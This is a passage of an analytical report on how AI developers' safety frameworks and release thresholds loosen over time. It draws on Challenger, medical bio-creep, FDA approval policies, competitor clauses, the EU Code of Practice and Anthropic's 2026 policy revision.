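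### Why developers announce loosening less often

Developers are less likely to announce a weakening fully than a strengthening, and Zhu considers two explanations from the study of organisations.

Vaughan's term "structural secrecy" describes how the division of work in an organisation can hide a problem's seriousness from the people responsible for oversight, without anyone concealing it. At NASA, reviewers at the lowest level held day-long arguments over thick packs of charts. By the top level, the charts had shrunk to two pages and the discussion to ten minutes. Thiokol's 18-page analysis of the cold flight of January 1985 mentioned temperature, but the one-page chart shown to the top reviewers did not. Similarly, the staff who write a developer's changelog may describe the changes they meant to make and overlook any others.

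The second explanation is decoupling, in which an organisation separates the formal structure it displays from what it does. A developer might publicise its new reports and committees without mentioning the promises it has weakened.

Zhu argues that structural secrecy explains why accounts are patchy but not why weakenings would be less visible, which decoupling does explain. He adds that decoupling need not be deliberate, since the people who write changelogs may just be enthusiastic about the new measures.

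The Challenger records suggest that decoupling and structural secrecy are harder to separate than this. A warning disappeared between the 18 pages and the single chart, so structural secrecy can favour good news too. Each level was preparing a case that the shuttle was ready to fly, and doubts were the easiest thing to cut. Comparing a developer's internal documents with its public ones would be a better test. If its private summary of a revision lists weakenings that the public changelog omits, that points to decoupling. If both omit the same changes, structural secrecy is more likely.

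### Learning or erosion?

Developers might also have loosened their standards because they set the first ones badly. Anthropic points out that language models "were essentially chat interfaces" when it wrote its policy in 2023, and that it always expected to revise the text as models changed. Some of the lessons developers cite are convincing, such as OpenAI's case for testing safeguards directly.

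It can be hard to tell whether a standard has loosened because people have learned more or because it has eroded, as NASA's treatment of the shuttle's turbine blades shows. Under the original rule, NASA could certify an engine for a given running time if two sample engines had each run for twice as long without failing. It later applied the rule to separate parts. The earliest cracks in a fuel pump's blades appeared after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, and NASA set the limit at 1,375 seconds instead of half that. It then counted only a broken blade as a failure, not a cracked one. NASA reasoned that cracks grow slowly, so inspectors would find them between flights. Feynman conceded that this "may in fact be true", and three engines had run for about 3,000 seconds with cracked blades without the blades breaking. But nobody had shown that a crack could never break a blade during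 a flight, and some later tests produced cracks after only 1,150 seconds.

Zhu found three loosenings for every tightening across all kinds of commitment, which does not fit the idea that the early AI thresholds were rough guesses. Rough guesses should have turned out too lenient about as often as too strict, and developers would have tightened them about as often as they loosened them. The ratio could still reflect learning if the people who wrote the first standards deliberately made them cautious, and developers could support that explanation by publishing drafts and memos from 2023.

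The timing of changes across the industry would also help show whether thresholds loosen because developers have learned something or because standards are eroding. A developer that has learned a threshold is too strict should be willing to say so while its own models are far below it, even if only a competitor would benefit. If developers discover such faults mainly when their own next model is about to cross the threshold, erosion is the better explanation.

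The most direct evidence would come from measuring the danger that the threshold stands for, such as how fast a crack grows in the turbine blades or, for a biological threshold, how much further novices get in a laboratory with a model's help. Anthropic's laboratory trial left it unclear how much a model helps novices.

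## How can small allowances accumulate over many releases?

A developer can keep the same rule for years and still accept more risk with every release, if the rule compares each new model with the one before it. Suppose that a model may be up to 10% riskier than its predecessor. If R₀ is the risk of the first model, g is the allowance and n is the number of later releases, the highest risk that the rule permits is

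Rₙ = R₀ × (1 + g)ⁿ

If each release may carry 10% more risk than the one before it, the permitted risk reaches about 2.1 times the original after eight releases (1.1⁸) and nearly ten times after 24. Even a 2% allowance doubles the permitted risk after about 35 releases. Every release complies with the rule, and the text of the framework stays the same.

The formula gives an upper limit. A release might use only part of its allowance, and a safer model lowers the limit for its successor. But developers try to make each model more capable, so unless safeguards improve as quickly, most releases will probably be riskier than the one before.

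Small allowances can add up even when each one is too small to notice. The earlier example was an invented developer that releases a model if its safeguards stop at least 190 of 200 attacks. Suppose it replaces that pass mark with a rule that each release may stop at most two fewer attacks than the last. Starting from 190, the safeguards may stop only 174 attacks after eight releases, and successful attacks would rise from 10 to 26. If the testers repeated their 200 attempts on an unchanged model, chance alone would typically shift the count by about three, so a drop of two would look like noise.

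Real frameworks contain comparisons of this kind. OpenAI's list of deployments that need assessment includes incremental updates with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". Several updates could each fall short of that and still add up to a large change. But OpenAI also promises to assess any deployment that might plausibly reach a capability threshold whose risks it has not yet addressed, even if the latest update is small.

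### Bio-creep in medicine

Medical statisticians call this kind of drift bio-creep. A company with a new drug often runs a non-inferiority trial, which has to show only that the drug is not worse than the established one by more than a set margin. This can be reasonable, since the new drug may be cheaper or have fewer side effects. But suppose the established drug cures 80% of patients and the margin is five points. A drug that cures 76% might pass and become the comparison for the next, which might cure 72%. After seven such approvals, the standard treatment would cure 52%, which is hardly an improvement if half of patients recover without treatment.

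The burden of proof slows the drift because the company must show that the loss is smaller than five points. A drug that is four points worse would need a very large trial to show this reliably. If the rule instead approved a drug unless someone proved it was worse, a small trial that detected no difference would be enough. The cautious and lenient rules for reading evidence about AI models differ in the same way.

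In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) studied how bio-creep could affect software that learns from new data. Until then, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved only "locked" algorithms, which do not change after approval. In 2019 it proposed letting a company make future changes without asking again, provided the FDA had approved the company's plan for them. The proposal did not specify how to decide which changes were good enough.

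The FDA now calls these plans predetermined change control plans. Congress gave them a legal basis in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance on their use for AI-enabled devices in December 2024. The company describes the planned changes and the tests each must pass.

Feng and her colleagues compared six policies for approving changes to a program that sorts patients into ill and healthy. They measured the program's sensitivity (the share of ill patients it detects) and its specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). Under the policies that required a comparison, a new version had to be better on at least one measure and no more than five points worse on the other.

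In one simulation, the manufacturer proposed a slightly worse version in each of 200 rounds. Each version lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, and the measure that lost points alternated from round to round. Each version was therefore acceptable compared with the one before, but both measures fell by 1.25 points every two rounds. In another simulation, the proposals improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement.

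The table gives results from 50 runs of each simulation. A bad approval is one that would be unacceptable compared with any version already approved. The figures are the highest average number of bad approvals within a window of about 15 rounds.

| Policy | What a new version is compared with | Steady decline: bad approvals | Steady decline: final sensitivity | Rise and fall: bad approvals | Rise and fall: final sensitivity |
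|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | Nothing, so every version passes | Left out | Left out | 15 | 71.1% |
| Reset | The last approved version | 1.18 | 71.5% | 0.02 | 80.1% |
| Baseline | The first version | 0.06 | 77.9% | 6.3 | 74.9% |
| BAC | Every approved version, within an error budget | 0 | 77.8% | 0 | 79.9% |
| BABR | As for BAC, but real improvements add to the budget | 0 | 77.7% | 0 | 79.9% |
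| Fixed | No new version passes | 0 | 78.8% | 0 | 69.7% |

Under steady decline, the Reset policy approved about nine updates, and both measures fell by roughly seven points, more than the five-point margin was meant to allow. The Baseline policy prevented nearly all of this loss by comparing every new version with the first.

The Baseline policy did badly when quality rose and fell. The first version detected only about 70% of ill patients, so once the software had improved, the manufacturer could give up most of the gains and still pass. A fixed baseline stops a product from falling far below its starting point, but it does not protect later improvements. The BAC and BABR policies did well in both simulations because they compared each proposal with the earlier approved versions as well as the latest one.

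Because of this protection, BAC approved updates more slowly than Reset when every proposal was a real improvement of four points, and its average sensitivity over the run was nearly two points lower. Feng and colleagues also mostly assumed that the patients and the data stayed the same. When they let the ranking of the versions change over time, BAC approved versions that looked good only briefly, and it ended with 63% sensitivity, compared with 77% for keeping the first version. A follow-up, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), addresses approval under changing conditions.

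AI developers would find these policies harder to apply, because they may never learn how much a model would have helped an attacker, whereas a hospital eventually learns which patients were ill. Attackers also find new methods, so the safeguards that ranked best last year may no longer do so.

### Passing by luck

Repeated testing can let an unsafe model through even if the baseline never moves. Suppose an unsafe model has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck, and the developer will release it after any pass. Over ten independent attempts, the chance that it passes at least once is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

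The developer may not be trying to cheat. It might change the model after each failure, believe it has fixed the problem, and test again. If none of the changes work, each retest is another chance to pass by luck. There is the same 40% chance that at least one of ten different unsafe models will pass if each takes the test once. If only three of the ten are unsafe, the chance of a false pass falls to about 14%, because a safe model cannot pass falsely.

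Attempts on the same test are seldom independent, because the test has the same blind spots each time. If all ten attempts always had the same outcome, the chance of at least one false pass would stay at 5%. If there were a 50% chance that the attempts were linked in this way and a 50% chance that they were independent, it would be about 23%. Correlation therefore makes a false pass less likely, but also harder to catch. An unsafe model that passed once would fail an independent retest 95% of the time, but it would always pass a fully correlated one, so ten passes would be no stronger evidence of safety than one.

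An error budget limits the chance of a false pass over the whole sequence of attempts. To keep that chance at or below 5% across ten attempts, the developer can limit it to 0.5% for each attempt. This works however the attempts' results are correlated, because the chance of at least one false pass cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances. But a stricter test also fails more safe models, unless the developer makes the test longer or more accurate.

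A developer with no planned last release cannot divide the budget so simply. If every test uses up part of a fixed sum, later tests eventually have almost nothing left and hardly any model can pass. The BAC policy avoids this by limiting the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 within a moving window. Each test uses part of that allowance, which becomes available again when the test drops out of the window. Errors can still accumulate over periods longer than the window.

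BABR adds to the budget when a version proves better than the previous benchmark. A manufacturer cannot increase the budget by alternating between two versions that are each acceptable compared with the other, because a new benchmark has to be an improvement. Even so, Feng and colleagues concluded that neither policy could control errors indefinitely without losing much of the benefit of updates. They suggested that experts could do a full review every couple of years, with an automatic policy handling approvals in between.

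To use an error budget, an AI developer would have to record every attempt, including the failures. It would also need fresh test material, because a model tuned to a reused test can pass without becoming safer. Finally, it would need to estimate how often an unsafe model would pass. Developers could perhaps do this for automated tests, but nobody knows the error rate of the expert judgement they increasingly rely on.

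### When the baseline is a competitor's model

A developer can also compare its model with other companies' models, which it does not control. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI brief by Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published frameworks did so explicitly or implicitly as of October 2025. The table shows what another company's release could change under each framework.

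| Framework | What could change | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Its own restrictions | An "extreme emergency", and only after consulting governments |
| Anthropic, October 2024 to May 2025 | Its own safeguards | Another developer has passed a threshold, or soon will, without equivalent safeguards |
| OpenAI, version 2 | The safeguards it requires for the same type of capability | Another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, and OpenAI meets further conditions |
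| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | The level of security | The model's abilities are not meaningfully different from those of public models with weaker security |
| Meta, February 2025 | Whether a model counts as "critical" | The harm could happen without "this particular model" |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | How much extra ability a model is judged to provide | The comparison includes models that anyone can download |
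| Amazon, February 2025 | How much extra help a model is judged to provide | The comparison covers public research and existing tools, which might include models |

The OpenAI and Google DeepMind clauses allow the companies to lower the protection they require. Meta's clause allows a competitor's release to raise the capability threshold itself, because a new model is then less likely to be the only source of a danger. Anthropic widened its clause in 2024 from an emergency exception to a more general one, and has since replaced it with the appendix on competitors in version 3.0.

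OpenAI sets the most detailed conditions, in section 4.3 of its framework. It must first "rigorously confirm" that the other developer has released such a model. It may then lower its own safeguards only if doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm and OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support that claim. The clause still drew criticism when OpenAI published it (Fortune, 2025).

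Under Section 4.2 of the same framework, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", among other factors, when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient for a release. The section does not repeat the requirements for rigorous confirmation and public acknowledgement, so a competitor's weak safeguards could influence an ordinary release decision without OpenAI announcing an adjustment.

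There is a good case for considering marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what already exists. If an attacker can already download an equally helpful model, strict safeguards on a new one may prevent little harm while hindering honest users. Marginal risk is also easier to measure than total risk. Williams and colleagues point out that catastrophes are too rare to give a reliable estimate of a model's total risk, but testers can compare what people achieve with and without the model.

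The argument is most convincing for theft. A thief gains little from stealing a model if a better one is free to download. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a voluntary code for developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI models, follows this reasoning. It exempts a model from its security commitment if the model is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download.

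The argument is weaker for harms that grow with the number of users. If one company's chatbot gives dangerous health advice, a second company that removes its own protections exposes more people to the same danger. A second release with weak safeguards can also add harm when the two models have different strengths, because together they can be more harmful than either would be alone.

Other industries apply relative standards more strictly. A principle in European transport regulation requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art, so g in the formula is zero and no allowance accumulates. The principle also compares a new system with good current practice, whereas an AI developer's competitor clause can use a careless company as the baseline. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine a regulator letting an aviation company relax its safety measures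 because a competitor had caused more deaths.

### Two developers who follow each other

Suppose that developers A and B take turns releasing models, and each accepts up to 10% more risk than the other's last release. If A's first model has a risk of 100, B may go to 110 and A's next model to 121. A has then raised its own risk by 21% from one release to the next, although the rule allows only a 10% increase over B's. After eight more releases following A's first, four by each developer, the permitted risk is about 214. Neither developer needs to gain a commercial advantage for this to happen, unlike in the release game.

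OpenAI's condition that it must stay more protective than the other developer would prevent this accumulation if both developers adopted it and measured their safeguards correctly. Suppose A's safeguards stop 90% of attacks and B's stop 95%. B could weaken its safeguards until they stop 91%, but A could not then weaken its own, because they would be less protective than B's.

Measuring a competitor's safeguards correctly is hard, because developers struggle to assess even their own models and competitors may keep some safeguards secret. Williams and colleagues found that the frameworks do not explain how a company would compare its safeguards with a competitor's. Suppose each developer underestimates the other's safeguards by three percentage points, perhaps because it cannot see how the other monitors accounts, and sets its own safeguards one point above that estimate.

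| Who adjusts | Attacks the other developer really stops | Its estimate of that figure | Its own new level |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 90% | 87% | 88% |
| A | 88% | 85% | 86% |
| B | 86% | 83% | 84% |
| A | 84% | 81% | 82% |

After four adjustments, A's safeguards let through 18% of attacks instead of 10%, although each developer believed it was the more careful one. The duty to share information could stop this cycle if it led the other developer to correct the mistake before the safeguards changed. But OpenAI promises only to acknowledge an adjustment publicly, not to wait for a reply.

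With more than two developers, safeguards could fall suddenly, because a single careless release could lead several companies to lower theirs at once. Stelling and colleagues treat a collective weakening of standards as something the clauses could enable. The existence of the clauses does not show that any company has lowered its safeguards in response to another's release.

### Fixed baselines and ceilings

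A fixed baseline keeps small allowances from compounding, because developers compare every release with the same reference point. OpenAI has used a 2021 baseline for biology, and in May 2025 Anthropic compared its models with the online resources of 2023, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025). The Forum says a fixed year prevents a "shifting goalpost" as general tools improve.

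The Forum also warns that a fixed baseline year may be too inflexible as the wider risk changes. Eventually nearly every new model will far exceed the tools of 2021, and the comparison will no longer distinguish one release from another. Trials will also become harder to run, since the control group would have to work without tools its members use every day. A developer could reduce the first problem by reporting each model's effect against both the fixed baseline and current tools. Readers could then see how much the total effect had grown and how much the latest release had added.

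An absolute ceiling directly limits the total increase in risk. If each release may be 10% riskier than the last but never more than 50% riskier than the first, the ceiling takes effect at the fifth release after the first, which could otherwise be 61% riskier than the first. Stelling and colleagues argue that an explicit limit also makes weakening visible, because without one a developer sets the acceptable risk implicitly through its choice of safeguards. All twelve companies they assessed scored below 25% on defining such a limit.

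Nobody can measure catastrophic risk well enough to say when a model is 50% riskier, so a developer would need to limit something it can test, such as the share of attacks that get past its safeguards. It would also have to keep the test attacks up to date, or the same score would come to mean less protection.

The EU code requires each signatory to set and justify its own criteria for acceptable risk. For the main catastrophic risks, these criteria must include measurable tiers based on what a model can do. The signatory must also leave a safety margin for problems such as tests missing some of a model's abilities or users getting around its safeguards. It may proceed with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must restrict, withhold or withdraw the model as necessary.

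This works as a ceiling only if the criteria do not change. The code sets no common figure, and a signatory must always have at least one tier that its model has not reached, so a company whose model reaches the top tier has to define a higher one. Adding a tier need not loosen anything if each tier keeps its safeguards, but a company could set the new tier's requirements too low.

### The EU's rule on reference models

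Under the same code, a developer can skip some checks on a new model, such as outside evaluations for the risk in question, if the model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains large, medium and small models together. The company can avoid repeating much of the work if it protects all of them in a similar way and shows that the largest is safe.

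The code's appendix, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, sets three conditions for a reference model:

1. It was on the market before the code's publication in July 2025, or it has been through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the EU's AI Office has received the report.
2. The developer knows enough about its design, abilities and safeguards.
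3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The new model must then meet three conditions of its own:

1. The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
2. On light benchmarks of general and dangerous abilities, it scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor increases that do not materially raise the risk.
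3. There are no known differences likely to raise the risk materially, and no other reasonable grounds to think that it has risen.

The developer must also leave a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement errors and missing information. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or to complete the checks it skipped.

These conditions address several of the ways allowances accumulate. The new model must score no higher than the reference, so there is no general allowance like the 10% in the formula. A developer seldom knows enough about a competitor's model to use it as a reference. Under the second condition, the developer is assumed to know enough only about its own models and those for which it has all the information a full assessment would need.

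The first condition also seems to prevent a chain in which each model qualifies for fewer checks by comparison with the last. Suppose a developer skips some checks on model B because it resembles model A. The developer could not then use B as the reference for model C, because B has not had the full assessment. The code does not make this explicit, and a developer might argue that B's shortened assessment was complete for its purpose. If the AI Office accepted that argument, the "minor increases" that a developer may disregard could add up from model to model.

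Two weaknesses remain even on the strict reading. A model from before July 2025 can serve as a reference without having had the full assessment, although it must still meet the other two conditions. A light benchmark can also fail to distinguish a dangerous model from a safe one. If the new model and the reference model both score 100%, the new model meets the condition on scores however much more capable it is, and the developer has to detect the difference some other way.

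## Do thresholds fixed in advance hold?

A ceiling or a fixed baseline limits later releases only if the developer leaves it in place. The temptation to move it is greatest just after a test, when everyone knows which model it would block. Fixing the threshold before the test does not remove that temptation, a problem economists call time inconsistency.

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described time inconsistency in 1977, in *Rules Rather than Discretion*. A plan is time-inconsistent if it is the best plan when it is made but not when it is time to carry it out, even though nothing unexpected has happened in between. One of their examples is a government that wants no houses on a flood plain and announces that it will never build dams or levees there. If people believed the announcement, they would build elsewhere. But once there are houses on the plain, the government's best choice is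 to protect them. People foresee this, so they build the houses, and the government builds the levees.

The government in this example means well and has the facts right, whereas NASA's managers misjudged the danger of the O-rings. A developer could likewise make a promise sincerely, assess its model correctly, and still have a reason to break the promise.

### A promise about Release 3

Suppose the invented developer from the earlier examples has not yet trained Release 3. It considers promising to hold back any model that scores above 40 until an outside team has failed to defeat the safeguards. The promise would immediately bring benefits worth 6, because cautious customers would sign contracts and good researchers would accept jobs. Release 3 has a one in five chance of crossing the threshold, in which case the developer would lose 10 by waiting. If it broke the promise, it would lose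 3 through damage to its reputation.

| The promise | Expected value to the developer |
|---|---|
| Nobody believes it | 0 |
| People believe it, and the developer would keep it | 6 − (0.2 × 10) = 4 |
| People believe it, and the developer would break it | 6 − (0.2 × 3) = 5.4 |

Before the test, making a promise and keeping it is worth 4 to the developer, which is more than making no promise. Then Release 3 crosses the threshold. The developer has already received the 6 and would lose 10 by waiting but 3 by releasing, so it releases. Customers and researchers who can foresee this will not believe the promise, and the developer gets nothing.

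The developer would therefore benefit from facing a penalty for breaking its promise. A contract that added a penalty of 8 would raise its total loss from breaking the promise to 11, and the developer would wait. In practice, few companies would openly break such a promise when they could amend the threshold first, which probably does less harm to their reputation. So a penalty for breaches does little unless something also restricts amendments.

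Whether staff believe the promise also affects how soon the safeguards are ready. Staff who expect an exception will put other work first, much as people build on the flood plain when they expect levees. The safeguards are then unfinished when the result arrives, and the release has to wait longer for them. If staff expect the rule to hold, they start early, and keeping the promise may require very little delay.

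The calculation assumes that 40 is a sensible threshold. If it is much too strict, the developer loses 10 to a delay that prevents no harm, and it would have done better to keep its discretion. Fixing a threshold in advance makes sense when the temptation to loosen it is a bigger problem than ignorance about where it should be.

### Outcomes fixed in advance in medicine

Clinical trials offer the best evidence that choosing the measure of success beforehand changes what people find. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015), Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin compared 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease, funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute between 1970 and 2012. For each trial, they recorded whether the treatment significantly improved the primary outcome, the result that decides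 whether a trial has succeeded.

Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 (57%) reported a significant benefit, compared with only two of the 25 published later (8%). Only the later investigators had named their primary outcome in a public registry. Twelve of the later trials found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If those investigators had been free to choose their outcome afterwards, about half of the later trials could have claimed success, close to the earlier rate.

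Kaplan and Irvin compared two periods and did not control which trials were registered, so changes other than registration could have contributed. Ordinary care for heart disease improved over those decades, which left less for a new drug to add. But they found no shift in the share of trials that used a placebo, and industry funding was not associated with a positive result. Better ordinary care alone probably doesn't explain a fall from 57% to 8% either.

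Registration did not stop investigators from switching outcomes. In *Comparison of Registered and Published Primary Outcomes in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2009), Sylvain Mathieu and colleagues found that 46 of 147 properly registered trials (31%) had some discrepancy between the registered and published primary outcomes. They could judge the effect of the discrepancy in 23 of these, and in 19 it favoured a statistically significant result.

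Ten years later, Ben Goldacre and colleagues found much the same in *COMPare*, a study of all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks. They judged that 58 needed a correction and wrote to the journals about each one. The journals published 23 of the letters. All five had endorsed standards that forbid undeclared switching, so a public record and an official rule were not enough without enforcement. The registry did let researchers count the switches, which would have been impossible for most trials of the 1980s.

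AI evaluators have borrowed part of this method. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues reported a preregistered laboratory trial of whether language models help novices with biology. They assigned 153 novices to work either with language models or with only the internet. About 5% of the group with models and 7% of the internet-only group completed the main sequence of tasks, so the models made no detectable difference to the primary outcome. The group with models did better on four of the five separate tasks, though not significantly. Someone could have stressed those four tasks to raise an alarm or ignored them to dismiss the risk. Because the team named its primary outcome in advance, readers know which result was the planned test and which were leads to follow up.

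That trial fixed an outcome in advance, but no release decision depended on it. No developer appears to register a numerical release threshold with an outside body before it tests a model. xAI came close when it put a limit on dishonesty in its framework, but it later removed the limit. Anthropic's first policy called for tests that its board had approved in advance, but the company dropped this requirement in 2024 because its best tests changed too often.

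Medical researchers have an answer to Anthropic's difficulty. They may revise their plan for analysing a trial until they learn which patients received which treatment, and they record the revisions. A developer could likewise improve its tests up to the day it runs them on the new model, then freeze both the tests and the threshold before it knows the score. Frequent improvements to the tests are a good reason to freeze them that late.

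### What hard commitments did inside Anthropic

Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's February 2026 revision, published a detailed account of how the earlier promises had worked in practice. He had helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, and he wanted them to push companies into building safeguards quickly, to try out practices that a law might later require, and to build agreement about the risks. He wrote that getting one company to pause on its own was never among his main aims.

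Karnofsky credits the policy with making Claude harder to jailbreak for weapons purposes than it would otherwise have been. Researchers prioritized classifiers largely because of the policy, but the classifiers also needed work from many departments. Engineers had to fit them into the live systems and keep them cheap to run. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests had been blocked, decided who should be exempt, and made sure partner platforms ran the same checks. Each group had other priorities, but a public goal backed by the leadership gave them a shared reason to finish the job. Karnofsky is unsure that the work deserved so much effort.

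The promise on security had more mixed effects. Some staff thought it meant that even a skilled employee with authorised access must be unable to steal a model, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought the standard did not cover such employees, and he believes Anthropic probably met this easier version even without its main new control, a limit on how much data can leave its systems. He worries that the company concentrated on a few prominent measures and neglected routine security. The amendment of May 2025, just before the release of Claude Opus 4, adopted the easier reading.

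The next levels up were a bigger problem. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching them within two years, and staff generally understood the policy to require protection against theft by states at that point. Karnofsky saw no way to achieve this in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or accepting a similar slowdown. Staff could gamble on long shots, or make gradual improvements and hope that models reached the threshold late. Neither course had the urgency of the earlier work on jailbreaks.

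He also felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities, because the opposite finding would have obliged Anthropic to slow down alone. He does not think this pressure led the company to an unreasonable decision. He concluded that goals motivate work best when they are ambitious but achievable, and the Frontier Safety Roadmap follows that idea.

Critics replied that Anthropic had presented the policy as unconditional. One said that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance, and that he should hold Anthropic to it. He argued that if the promise had depended on what other companies did, Anthropic could have written that down. He added that a company has not committed itself to pause if it can rewrite the commitment whenever pausing looks unwise. Another critic said that people had made career decisions because of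 the promise.

Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression it gave, but pointed out that such policies had always allowed for revision. In his 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, he wrote that developers would delay if safeguards were not ready, but he also suggested an escape clause for cases where a less careful competitor was close behind. He was surprised at how few people could say exactly what they had been promised and by whom.

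The critics have the better case on how Anthropic presented the promise. The main wording of the pledge to pause was unconditional, and readers would not expect Anthropic to use a general right to amend the text to cancel its central commitment. Outsiders can't check the private conversations, but the published wording is enough to support the critics' case.

Karnofsky's evidence about the effects is harder to dismiss. He works for Anthropic and was defending a change he had led, but he admitted that the company's judgement was under pressure, which does not flatter Anthropic. His admission is first-hand support for a worry that Williams and Freund also raised. Still, any threshold with a real consequence creates that pressure. Anthropic relieved it by removing the consequence, but it could instead have given the judgement to people whom the consequence would not affect.

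Karnofsky's account also weakens the claim that the change came from learning. He wrote that in 2023 he already thought protection against state theft was unachievable if AI advanced very quickly, but he had expected companies to object to impossible targets, or someone to work out a solution later. By 2026 the obstacle was much the same but the deadline was closer, which is how a time-inconsistent promise fails. But Anthropic did keep a demanding promise on jailbreaks that it had made before it had the means to fulfil it.

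### Rules for changing the rules

Karnofsky began to push for the new policy in February 2025 and it took effect a year later, so Anthropic's procedures slowed the change. Under version 3.0, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose amendments, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect, so it need not give advance notice.

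Stricter amendment rules would each block a different route to a lower standard.

| Rule | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| An independent body must approve changes | Managers loosen a threshold that delays their own product | The body may rely on those managers for its information |
| Changes take effect after 90 days' notice | A threshold moves in the week before a launch | A developer that can forecast its scores gives notice early |
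| No change applies to a model under review | The developer rewrites the rule for the model it stopped | The developer relabels the model as a new one |
| Tightening is immediate, but loosening is slow or forbidden | A quick retreat, without blocking quick repairs | Drafters make the first version lenient |
| The threshold sits well below the dangerous level | A narrow miss lets a dangerous model through | People argue about the size of the margin |
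| Each threshold comes with a written reason | A later edit ignores the original purpose | A vague reason fits almost any edit |

The notice period would have kept Anthropic from applying its changed security standard to Claude Opus 4, which it released eight days after the change. It would not have affected how OpenAI applied its rule to GPT-5.3-Codex, because OpenAI called its reading a clarification and did not amend the text. A rule on models under review could cover both cases if it also required the developer to apply the stricter reading of any ambiguous passage.

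Such a rule needs a starting point. "Under review" could mean the final weeks of testing or the whole period since training began. The earlier start is safer, because forecasts and partial results reveal a lot about a model before its formal tests.

Even then, the rule mainly delays the effect of a looser threshold. The invented developer's Release 3 counts as 42 against a threshold of 40. If the developer raises the threshold to 60 while Release 3 is under review, that release must still wait. Release 4 counts as 53, and if its training begins after the change, it goes out without safeguards. The delay gives outsiders one release in which to object.

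Forbidding any loosening would close that gap, but drafters would presumably respond by making their first policies less ambitious. Karnofsky said he would have pushed for a far less ambitious first policy had he known that people would treat every relaxation as dishonourable. A slower procedure for loosening gives drafters less reason to do this than a ban would, and it still lets them correct real mistakes.

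If the developer records why it chose 40, outsiders can recognise a correction more easily, because they can check whether new evidence undermines that reason. Karnofsky describes a milder version of this at Anthropic. When staff considered changing the classifiers or granting exemptions, people often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in its next report on safeguards.

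Under one stronger approval rule in Version 3.0, both the board and the trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report if Anthropic's decision to proceed relies heavily on the argument that competitors impose the risk anyway. The company must also explain how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', and what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. But the trust has only a consultative role in amendments, so the board could remove the trust's right of approval without its consent.

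Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has published the kind of stable criteria that would help thresholds hold. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, a 2025 paper by Francesca Favarò and colleagues, describes how the company can decide whether a new version of its driving software is ready for the road. Reviewers assess each new version's residual risk against criteria that do not depend on how the software works. The paper also covers how the company should organise the approval decision.

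Under this approach, the invented developer would separate the criterion from the test. The criterion might be that a novice with the model gets no further into a defended network than a novice without it. The developer could replace its 100 simulated break-ins whenever they became dated, as long as it showed that the new ones measured the same thing. Anthropic has complained that good tests change often, but those changes would not require the developer to change the criterion.

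The comparison has limits. Every version of Waymo's software does the same job, whereas a new AI model may be able to do harm that nobody had thought to write a criterion for. Waymo also learns fairly soon from crashes whether its reviewers were too optimistic. The guidelines concern methods of judgement, so they don't give outsiders numerical pass marks to hold the company to. Waymo decides for itself when its software is ready, much as AI developers do.

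### Promises that depend on competitors

In the release game, a developer could promise to stay strict as long as its competitor did. In its appendix on competitors, Anthropic similarly promises to delay highly capable models if it is clearly ahead or if all its competitors with such models have strong safety measures.

Anthropic includes a third case that does not involve delay. If it has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard, it will make a significant effort to match that safeguard, provided it can do so at similar or lower cost. This could spread inexpensive improvements through the industry, but the commitment does not cover an expensive safeguard that only one careful company has adopted.

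The second promise is fragile because it requires all competitors to have strong measures. Suppose that each competitor has an 80% chance of giving Anthropic strong evidence of its safety, independently of the others. The promise would then apply 64% of the time with two competitors and 41% of the time with four. One secretive company is enough to release Anthropic from the promise, even if that company's safeguards are excellent.

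Anthropic could instead have promised to delay unless it had evidence that others were careless. Karnofsky opposes commitments that take effect when evidence about competitors is missing, because they could force a very damaging pause that nobody thinks is useful. His concern is fair, since competitors may have good reasons to keep their safeguards secret. He sees the appendix as a signal of intentions and expects it to do little good or harm.

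Competitors have some reason to supply the evidence. A company that proves its safeguards are strong helps bring Anthropic's promise into force, which protects the company from being undercut. But it loses this incentive if it expects another company to withhold evidence. An outside body that examined every developer in the same way would solve this problem, and the proposals of late 2026 are a step towards creating one.

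### Shared limits and laws on pace

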